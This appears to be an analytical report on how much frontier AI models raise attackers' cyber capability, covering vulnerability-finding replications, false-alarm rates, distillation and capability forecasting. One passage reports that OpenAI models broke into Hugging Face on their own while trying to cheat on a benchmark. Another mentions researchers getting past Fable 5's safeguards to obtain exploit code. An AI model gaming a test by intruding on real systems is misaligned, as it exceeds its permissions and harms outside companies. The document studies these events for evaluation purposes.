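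Data on exploited flaws also show no sudden jump in that period. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 45% more published flaws than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws newly known to be under attack, for a total of 495. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025. However, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

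Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the 1.4% rate for all flaws. With so few cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Attackers had used one of the 126 Glasswing findings with published CVE numbers.

Garrity concludes that frontier models have been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". But these figures are weak evidence about uplift, because they record who found a flaw, not what the attacker used to exploit it. A criminal can exploit a flaw that AI found by hand, or use AI to exploit one that a person found. Attackers also often take months to start exploiting a flaw. Until June, Anthropic restricted its Mythos-class models to selected organisations, so few attackers can have had access to one during the period.

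Even a detailed report on an attack rarely shows what the attackers would have achieved without AI. An AI developer can see what people ask its model to do, but often not what happens on the victim's network. A security company can examine the network, but a command looks much the same there whether a person or a model wrote it. Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no record with any developer. The cases investigators see may also be unrepresentative, because careless attackers are easier to catch.

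Comparing the same group before and after it adopts AI isn't enough. Suppose a criminal group broke into 10 companies last year and 30 this year, after it began using AI. If similar groups without AI went from 10 to 22, then

effect of AI = (30 − 10) − (22 − 10) = 8

A report on the first group alone would suggest an effect of 20. Investigators would need data on comparable groups that don't use AI, and these may be hard to find or recognise. The groups that adopt AI may also be more ambitious, which would make even the figure of 8 too high.

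The intrusion at Hugging Face in July is unusual because no human was trying to attack the company. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke in by themselves while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the models linked at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The attack would not have happened without the models, and it is better evidence of capability than a test on a simulated network because the target was a working company. It still doesn't measure uplift, since a skilled human team might have found the same route, and nobody knows how long that would have taken. Anthropic's models also entered outside companies' systems during tests, but Anthropic says they neither found nor exploited any complex vulnerabilities. A break-in to a real system is therefore weak evidence of a model's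 skill until investigators establish how difficult the attack was.

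## Repeating a large model's findings with smaller models

Few of the organisations that searched software with Mythos Preview also ran a matched search with another model. The model's critics tried a quicker check. They took flaws that Mythos Preview had already found and looked at whether smaller models could find them too. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic presented certain flaws as evidence of a leap.
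2. A small, cheap model can find the same flaws.
3. An attacker without Mythos Preview could therefore use the small model.
4. So Mythos Preview gives that attacker little or no uplift.

This is the right kind of argument for a claim about uplift, because it compares the new model with an alternative that anyone can get. But step 3 doesn't follow if the small model had help that an attacker wouldn't have, and step 4 doesn't follow if Mythos Preview has other abilities that finding these flaws doesn't test, such as writing exploits.

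### AISLE's test

AISLE ran the best-known version of this check within days of the announcement, so the models are very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Its staff extracted the relevant function from the source code, explained where the function's data came from, and asked each model, in a single request and with no access to tools, to look for security flaws.

The first target was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which copied network data into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fitted. All eight models recognised the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

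The second target was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which is much subtler. To explain it, a model must combine a missing check with an error in how the program compares very large numbers. AISLE graded the answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, explained the whole flaw and proposed roughly the repair that OpenBSD had made. Kimi K2 got an A−, and the other six models ranged from B+ to F. Qwen3 32B got the F for calling the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios", although it had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly.

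AISLE also used a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but isn't. Several small models got it right, while many larger ones got it wrong. However, AISLE first ran this test in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 now passes it. From the three tests, AISLE concluded that cyber capability is "jagged", meaning it doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size or price. Mythos Preview took none of them, so the tests can't show how far ahead of the small models it would have been.

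AISLE has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells an AI system that finds and repairs flaws using models from several companies, and it argues in its post that the system matters more than the model. It also has relevant experience, having found more than 180 confirmed flaws by April. It published the full transcripts so that others could check its work.

### What the small models were spared

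The models in AISLE's test started from what Mythos Preview's search had found, whereas Mythos Preview had started with much less information. Carlini and colleagues gave it a whole project and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and each copy of it concentrated on a different file. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

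A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the original task to finding a needle in a haystack and AISLE's to telling a needle from a single straw. AISLE's prompts also contained hints. For the OpenBSD flaw, AISLE told the models to consider what happens when numbers wrap around, which is the hardest part of the explanation. AISLE acknowledges both points and calls its results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

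The models also only had to describe an attack. AISLE asked seven of them how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and all seven gave a plausible outline. It then described to them a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome in its working exploit. None of them proposed Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed others, but AISLE didn't try them, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

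This matters because the evidence for a leap in capability is strongest in exploitation, as the ExploitBench results showed. AISLE replies that defenders seldom need a working exploit. That is a fair point about Project Glasswing, but attackers do need one.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the isolated code had helped. Semgrep gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, either the whole file or only the flawed function, and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model ran eight times on each version. With whole files, the models named the right function as their main finding in 3 of 80 runs and as a lesser finding in another 18.

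The models did far better when given only the function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 of their runs. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 gave the complete explanation once and most of it seven times, while Gemini missed the flaw every time. Semgrep's summary that none of the models finds either flaw without "extremely revealing hints" is therefore too strong for FreeBSD, unless giving them the right function counts as such a hint.

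Eight tries are also few compared with a thousand. A model that fails all eight could still have a true success rate of up to about 37%, more than enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Semgrep, like AISLE, sells software that narrows down where to look.

### The repaired code

A model that called every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the FreeBSD test. Judging a detector therefore takes two numbers:

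sensitivity = flawed functions flagged / all flawed functions

false-alarm rate = sound functions flagged / all sound functions

AISLE's first FreeBSD test measured only sensitivity. After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE called this "a very fair test" and repeated it with six models, three times each. All six found the original flaw every time. The table shows their results on the repaired code and their earlier OpenBSD grades.

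| Model | Repaired FreeBSD code correctly judged safe | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | C |

Together, the models raised 12 false alarms in 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes, but it was run just three times, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 70%.

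False alarms matter so much because flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which are flawed, and a model flags every flawed function but also half of the sound ones. It raises 4,995 false alarms along with its 10 hits. In general:

share of alarms that are real = (flawed × sensitivity) / (flawed × sensitivity + sound × false-alarm rate)

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Hits | Share of alarms that are real |
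|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,995 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 999 | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

If an expert needs half an hour to check each alarm, checking all the alarms in the top row would take more than a year of full-time work, and checking those in the bottom row about ten hours. This problem doesn't show up in a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound functions, where two thirds of the alarms from the model in the top row would be correct.

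The 12 false alarms in 18 runs probably overstate how often these models would be wrong on ordinary code. A repaired function looks almost exactly like the flawed one, whereas most functions don't resemble a known flaw. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to report a flaw, as AISLE suggests.

Asking the same model several times doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms, because the model may make the same error every time. Three of the six models were wrong in all three runs, often because they made the same mistake about whether a number could be negative. If a model instead flagged sound functions at random half the time, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false alarms from 4,995 to about 1,250.

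Running the program is a better filter. Carlini and colleagues let Mythos Preview test suspected flaws this way, with a tool that detects memory misuse. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, they had not yet found a false alarm with this check. So some of Mythos Preview's accuracy came from its set-up, and smaller models might also become more accurate if they could run the code. But this check, like the benchmarks that count only crashes, misses flaws that don't involve memory misuse.

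Anthropic also hadn't published the figure that critics wanted from AISLE, which is how often a model wrongly flags code before any filtering. Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, that without this rate for Mythos Preview, nobody could tell whether the showcased examples were representative. The later confirmation rates from Project Glasswing don't supply this figure, because they describe findings that had already passed the model's own checks.

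### Filtering by the surrounding system

AISLE replied that the system around the model should narrow the search and remove the false alarms. *System Over Model*, by AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort, describes a simple scanner built to test this. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, searches the file for flaws, and then reviews each finding several times, during which it can search the rest of the code. Nobody tells the model which function matters, and it never runs the program.

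Fort tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Three of the models had also been included in the test on repaired code, so their results can be compared.

| Result for the same three models | Function alone, one request | Whole file, with the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Original flaw found | 9 of 9 runs | 6 of 9 runs |
| False alarm on the repaired code | 4 of 9 runs | 1 of 9 runs |

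The filtering seems to have removed some false alarms and some hits, though nine runs are too few to measure either effect well. The second row counts only false alarms about this flaw. A scan of a whole file can raise other false alarms, which Fort's figures leave out.

Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model. Hundreds of findings remained after filtering. Fort took the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest and examined them with coding assistants. Several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD was still assessing. All the scans and tests together cost less than $100 in model fees.

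This is better evidence for AISLE's position than the original test, because nobody knew these flaws in advance. It still doesn't show that a small model can do the job alone, because the coding assistants and the reviewers did the final sorting. The $100 also doesn't include the reviewers' time. Fort writes that the scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had discovered with its full system, and doesn't report trying it on the subtle OpenBSD flaw.

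The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, thinks that more attempts can't make up for a lack of intelligence. In pass@k terms, if a model's chance p of understanding a flaw is zero, its chance after k attempts is also zero. When antirez tested weak models on the OpenBSD flaw, they invented problems and sometimes came close to the real one by accident. GPT-OSS-120b's A+ counts against the strongest form of antirez's claim, but the model had been given the function and the hint.

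clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* later ran Fort's scanner independently on about 50 FreeBSD files, roughly 20,000 lines, using two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 157 candidates, of which 30 passed its filters. The tester read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the flaw Mythos Preview had found. With GPT-OSS-20b, 21 findings passed, and the flaw Mythos Preview had found was marked uncertain.

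A single run would have been a poor guide to what either model could do. Both models at first appeared to have missed the flaw, but Gemma found it in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed 11 of 14 further reviews.

The false alarms were a more lasting problem. At 30 findings per 50 files, a scan of the whole kernel would produce about 21,000, while Fort reported hundreds. The real figure would probably be much lower, because these 50 files handle network traffic, where suspicious code is common. The two scans also used different models. Even so, the gap is too wide to assume that one scanner's false-alarm rate applies to another model or another part of the code.

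The same tester then added a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. It cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5, and when given the target flaw separately, the stage kept it all five times. This supports AISLE's claim that a better system can compensate for a weaker model. However, the tester had already seen the false alarms and knew the target when designing the stage, so it needs a trial on unfamiliar code.

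By June, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* was comparing AISLE's public record of confirmed flaws with Anthropic's. Such a count can help a customer choose between services. It provides little evidence about small models, because AISLE's full system can use any model, including large ones, and the count doesn't adjust for how much each company spent.

### The second replication

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported AISLE's test alongside one by another company, Vidoc Security. Vidoc's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Both were publicly available when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they belong in the baseline for measuring its uplift. Because both are large models, the test doesn't help to show that small models are enough.

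Vidoc Security used an open-source coding agent. The model first divided a file into chunks, then a separate copy of the model examined each chunk and could consult other files. Each model had three attempts at each of five published cases.

| Software | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan (encryption library) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | Partial | Partial |
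| wolfSSL (encryption library) | Partial | Partial |

In the wolfSSL case, the closest run identified the right place in the code and the missing check, but gave the wrong explanation of what the check was for. A maintainer who received that report might have fixed the wrong thing.

Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc Security's runs and in none of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split like that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that Vidoc Security's agent had the model examine small pieces of code one at a time. This gives some support to AISLE's claim that software can narrow the search, at least once someone has picked the file.

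Picking the file is a large part of the work. Vidoc Security says its method costs under $30 per file, so covering 35,000 kernel files could cost up to about $1 million. Fort's scanner covered them for less than $100, with a much weaker model and a less thorough search. Vidoc Security also doesn't give a count of false alarms. The flaw in the FreeBSD file was in one of 42 chunks, and the method's value depends heavily on what the model reported about the other 41. Vidoc Security says validating and ranking such reports is the hard part, and it sells tools for doing so. It didn't try to reproduce the working FreeBSD exploit.

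All these replications also test other models only on flaws that Mythos Preview found, so Mythos Preview scores 100% by construction. A flaw that a small model finds and Mythos Preview misses can't count. The targets are a small, selected sample, because in April Anthropic could describe only fewer than 1% of its findings without exposing unpatched software.

### The same argument over Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic used a similar argument in its own defence. On June 12, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on leading AI models.

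The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In their tests, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

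On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight weaker models that Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities".

If these tests were fair, someone who wanted those particular outputs could have got them from another model, so for those outputs Fable 5's capability gain, in the sense of Anthropic's draft severity scale, was close to zero. But Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of attempts, and "could identify" might describe a model that succeeded once in twenty tries. The company also had a strong interest in the result because its newest models were off the market.

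The outputs show much less about the model. Haiku 4.5 did far worse than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so if both small and large models can produce a demonstration, the task is too easy to show the difference between them. AISLE's eight-out-of-eight result on FreeBSD has the same limitation. In the same post, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model", and it didn't claim that the underlying model was ordinary.

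The important question for the government's decision was how much more the bypass could have unlocked. A few easy outputs are weak evidence that it would have failed on harder tasks, unless the researchers tried harder tasks and failed. Anthropic considered the technique narrow, and said that no tester had found a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. To check this, authorised testers would need to try the technique on tasks that weaker models can't do, because repeating the easy tasks on more weak models wouldn't show whether it works on harder ones.

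The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". It is unclear from his statement whether officials were persuaded by the comparison with weaker models or by the new classifier.

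### A test that could separate the positions

AISLE and its critics agree on more than their headlines suggest. Both accept that small models can recognise some serious flaws when shown the right code, and that many of them also raise false alarms. They disagree about whether a system built around a cheap model can search a whole program and deliver a list short enough to be useful. That comes down to a cost:

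cost per real flaw = (cost of running the model + alarms × cost of checking one) / real flaws found

The next table uses invented figures for the program with 10,000 functions and 10 flaws. Checking an alarm costs $50.

| Search | Cost of running the model | Alarms to check | Real flaws found | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, no filter | $100 | 5,005 | 10 | About $25,000 |
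| Cheap model, good filter | $100 | 50 | 8 | $325 |
| Expensive model | $20,000 | 20 | 10 | $2,100 |

A good filter makes the cheap model by far the least expensive way to find flaws, but without one it is the most expensive. If the cheap model still found all ten flaws, it would cost less to use than the expensive model as long as it flagged fewer than about 4% of the sound functions. Token prices, which Fort's comparison stresses, hardly matter until the false-alarm rate is low.

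Two published comparisons have some features of a decisive test. In one of them, in April, Carlini and colleagues ran three Anthropic models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash from each run. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 crashes at the two lowest severity levels and one at a higher level. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels and took complete control of ten programs. Each model had the same number of runs, and requiring a crash excluded false alarms, but the comparison included no small open-weight model and no system like AISLE's.

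Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) counted both missed flaws and false alarms. It used four codebases in which people had confirmed 144 flaws of one kind, missing permission checks that let one user reach another's data. Mythos found 20 of them (13.9%), and 80% of its reports were correct. The benchmark lists the open-weight model GLM 5.2 slightly ahead on both measures, at 16.0% and 82.6%, for $4.29 a run. Opus 5 found 38.2% of the flaws.

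GLM 5.2's narrow win may not be real. Semgrep gives GLM 5.2's cost as $0.23 per real flaw, which implies it found about 19 flaws, one fewer than Mythos, whereas 16.0% of 144 would be 23. The percentages may have different denominators. Semgrep also used a different method to match Mythos' findings to the known flaws, and could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once. The software around a model can greatly change the result, as GPT-5.6 Sol's share of flaws found varied 6.5-fold across three set-ups. The comparison is a reason to doubt that Mythos is best at finding every kind of flaw, but it can't show how much of Mythos' result is due to the model and how much to the product.

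A decisive test would extend the fixed-budget comparison described earlier in four ways:

- **Equal budgets:** the spending limit also covers filtering and expert checking, and each side may use any scaffold it likes.
- **Whole codebases:** nobody isolates a file or function for the model, although a scaffold may do so by itself.
- **Blind targets:** the people who write the prompts and filters don't know where the flaws are or what kind they are.
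- **False alarms counted:** the experts judge every alarm, or a random sample if there are too many.

The cheap models will find about as many real flaws as Mythos for the same total cost if AISLE is right, but will keep missing the subtle ones at any budget if antirez is right. The testers should therefore report results separately for simple and subtle flaws, since a single total could hide a large difference on the subtle ones. They should also score working exploits separately, because a cheap system might find as many flaws as Mythos and still leave an attacker unable to exploit them.

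## What smaller and distilled relatives show about a larger model

In the tests that repeated Mythos Preview's findings, small models represented the tools an attacker could use instead of Mythos Preview. People also use a small model's results to judge what a larger one can do. This is more justified when the two are related, either because one company trained both in a similar way or because the smaller model was trained on the larger one's answers.

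Outsiders usually reason from smaller models because they can't test the large one. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5's safeguards hide much of what its underlying model can do. Outsiders can run an open-weight model thousands of times and examine its internals. Cost is a smaller obstacle than access. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's cyber ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850, which many universities could afford.

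### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", which is usually larger. If the developer has the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn to match them. The standard loss, which is the number that training tries to make as small as possible, is

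loss = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability the teacher gives to token x, q(x) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The developer averages this sum over every position in the training text. Suppose the teacher gives three next tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is about 0.085, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that the student also learns from tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability.

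A developer with only the teacher's written answers trains the student to reproduce them:

loss = −log q(the token the teacher wrote)

If the teacher wrote the token it gave a 70% probability, the loss in the same example is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Training then pushes the student towards that token, but this one answer doesn't show that the teacher also gave the second token a reasonable probability. The student needs many answers to learn what a single set of probabilities would show. Outsiders who copy a closed model generally have to work from written answers.

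Developers seldom disclose whether they distilled a small model. For example, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), Microsoft's model card for a small security model, names the model Microsoft started from but doesn't mention distillation. As a result, people comparing a small model with a large one from the same company often don't know how closely the two are related.

### Which skills transfer

Common, short skills probably transfer better than rare, long chains of action, partly because rare skills seldom appear in the training data. If one answer in 100,000 contains a particular way of exploiting a browser, a million answers contain only ten examples of it.

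Small losses also add up over a long task, as they do on the cyber ranges. Suppose a teacher gets past each step 99.5% of the time and its student 98% of the time. The teacher would finish a five-step task 98% of the time and the student 90%, but on a 100-step task those rates would fall to 61% and 13%.

A student that copies successful runs also gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher may never have made them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) makes the related point that a record of one run is evidence of competence but isn't the competence itself. A record of a successful attack shows the route that worked, but not what the teacher would have done if that route had been blocked.

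Experiments have tested only parts of this reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports the results of training Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, on written solutions from three commercial models.

| What the student learned from | GSM8K (easier maths) | MATH (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions by commercial models | 52–55% | 12–16% |

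The written solutions added about 50 points over final answers alone on the easier problems, but only 1 to 5 on the harder ones. This fits the expected pattern, but harder problems aren't necessarily rarer or longer, and a larger student model might have learned more from the same solutions.

Skill at long tasks can also transfer from a stronger model to a student, at least with a suitable method. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student made its own attempts at long tasks, none of them cyberattacks, and could consult a stronger model during training. Tested without this adviser, it succeeded 59.8% of the time. When the researchers removed the distillation step but kept the adviser, the rate fell to 47.5%. Training the student to imitate the same advised runs was not an adequate substitute, which suggests that it matters whether a student learns from its own attempts.

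*CyberForge* (2026) provides some direct evidence from security. It describes student models of several sizes that learned from records of AI agents working on software flaws. On the benchmark SEC-bench, students improved in all six student-teacher pairings, by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points. The smallest student gained least, even though its training shifted it furthest towards the tasks its teacher could solve. A teacher's abilities don't strictly limit its student's, since a student with 31 billion parameters solved ten tasks that neither its teacher nor its own earlier version could solve.

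*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes small agents that learned from a language model how to defend simulated networks of 4 to 12 machines. The agents needed a longer distillation phase on larger networks. On the seven-machine network, an agent trained without the language model eventually did better on average than one trained with it.

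Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation can help a student model gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers contain little about cybersecurity, because general reasoning carries over. If so, the rarity of exploits in the training data matters less than one might expect. Anthropic doesn't give figures, and it made the claim while arguing against unauthorised distillation of its models. None of these studies compares how well a teacher's skill transfers on short cyber tasks and on long attacks, so the idea that it transfers less well on long attacks is still a conjecture.

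### What a small model's success implies

If a small model can do a task, a stronger relative can probably do it too under the same conditions, so the small model's score is a rough lower bound on the larger one's. The larger model may also have the abilities to do tasks that the small one failed.

In Anthropic's models, the floor set by a smaller model is much more useful for some stages of an attack than for others. On ExploitBench, Haiku 4.5 reached the faulty code almost as often as Mythos Preview, so it would have been an excellent guide to that stage. But it produced no complete exploits, and someone who had tested only Haiku 4.5 could not have known that a relative could complete 18. Similarly, the small models' success in AISLE's FreeBSD test sets no upper limit on what Mythos Preview can do.

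A larger model can do worse than a smaller relative on particular tasks if the smaller one has had special training for them. A newer or larger model may also give up sooner, as Opus 4.7 did on ExploitGym, where it solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6. A smaller model's score is therefore a more reliable floor for a larger model's average over many tasks than for its result on any single task.

Test conditions can also make a smaller model score higher than a larger one. If the small model gets fifty attempts and a hint, while the large one gets a single attempt without help, the small model's success is weak evidence of how the large one would do in its own test. Safeguards have a similar effect. Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's cyber tests when it couldn't hand requests to Opus 4.8, although much weaker models can do some of those tasks. A weaker relative's success therefore indicates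 the minimum that Fable 5's underlying model can do, but customers may get less than that from it.

### Forecasting from weaker models

Researchers have tried to replace this rough lower bound with a numerical forecast from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size or to the computation used to train it. Fitting a scaling law usually requires training a series of models, which most outsiders can't afford. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used existing models instead.

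They collected the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families and found that three underlying abilities accounted for about 97% of the variation. The most important was a kind of general ability, and the other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming. The method has two steps:

abilities = θ × log(training computation) + ν

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × abilities + α

θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same amount of computation. The second formula is the same for every family, so results from one company's model can help predict the performance of another's. This formula resembles the item-response formula that CAISI uses, but with three abilities instead of one.

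Ruan and colleagues held back the best models' scores on two tests of AI agents and predicted them from the weaker models. The predictions for GPT-4 were accurate and relied heavily on programming ability. This is encouraging for cyber forecasts, since hacking also requires programming, but neither test was about cybersecurity.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

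Forecasts are especially poor when the small models score close to zero, because almost any curve then fits the data. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Qwen2.5 family on a hard mathematics contest. An ordinary forecast based on the two smallest models gave a score close to 100% for the largest, which actually scored 12%.

Their solution is to give the models part of a worked answer. With enough help, even a weak model solves some problems, and its score rises smoothly as the hint gets longer. The researchers fit a single curve to all the results:

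chance of success = σ(b1 × log(size) + b2 × hint + b3)

The full version also allows for a minimum and a maximum score. To predict the large model's score on the original test, they enter its size and set the hint to zero. For the Qwen2.5 example, this reduced the error from 88 percentage points to 3. Across all model families and tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

An outsider would find it hard to match that accuracy, because the public usually gets only one trained copy of each size of model. In the most detailed experiment, the researchers had several independently trained copies of most sizes, and the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when they used only one of each. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested only mathematics and academic questions, not agents or cyber tasks.

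They suggest extending the method to agents by starting the model partway through a successful run. They estimate that one run on AISI's range would cost $3,000 to $5,000, assuming all 100 million tokens are charged at $30 or $50 per million. AISI's figure of about $85 for Opus 4.6 suggests that such a study could be much cheaper, although newer models may cost more.

Semgrep and AISLE gave models different amounts of help in their replications of Mythos Preview's findings, which is similar to giving these hints. A tester could vary the help systematically, from a function with an explanation to the function alone, the file and the whole project, and measure how quickly each model's success falls. Forecasting requires testing at more than one level of help, because a single level can't show how steep the fall is.

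One earlier forecast did cover cyber tasks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (February 2025) tested 17 models on the Cybench puzzles. They used a model's release date to predict its rating in a public ranking of chatbots, and then used the rating to predict its Cybench score. For January 2026 they forecast 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best available ones. They warned that these forecasts might be too low, because the method didn't allow for models that spend more computation on each task. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench by April 2026, which suggests that the warning was justified, though it isn't a direct test because it came three months after the forecast date.

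Mythos Preview would also have exceeded forecasts based on Epoch AI's and AISI's cyber trends. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 all scored zero for complete exploits on ExploitBench, so there was no trend to extend. Their scores differed on the earlier stages, which would have been more useful for forecasting.

### Kimi K3 and the distillation allegation

Kimi K3, the flagship model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is allegedly related to Anthropic's models. On July 22, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

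Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian noted that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to train a new model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Other AI experts objected that US officials had given no evidence.

Xian's argument makes it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. Fable 5 had also been public from June 9 to 12, before its suspension, and a developer can add a teacher model's answers late in training without restarting it.

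In September, Anthropic said it had traced over 23 million exchanges with its models between May and July to distillation by Moonshot. Its account mentions the Opus models but not Fable 5, and it doesn't say that the distillation produced K3. The company had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use. Anthropic's evidence thus supports a link between Moonshot and Opus more than the accusation that K3 came from Fable 5.

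UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 soon after its release. They switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws exploited as far as running the model's own code, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
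| Completed runs on The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. K3 could score 32% without completing an exploit because ExploitBench gives credit for earlier steps. The gap between zero and 20 is too large to be bad luck, since a model with a true success rate above about 9% would rarely fail on all 41 flaws.

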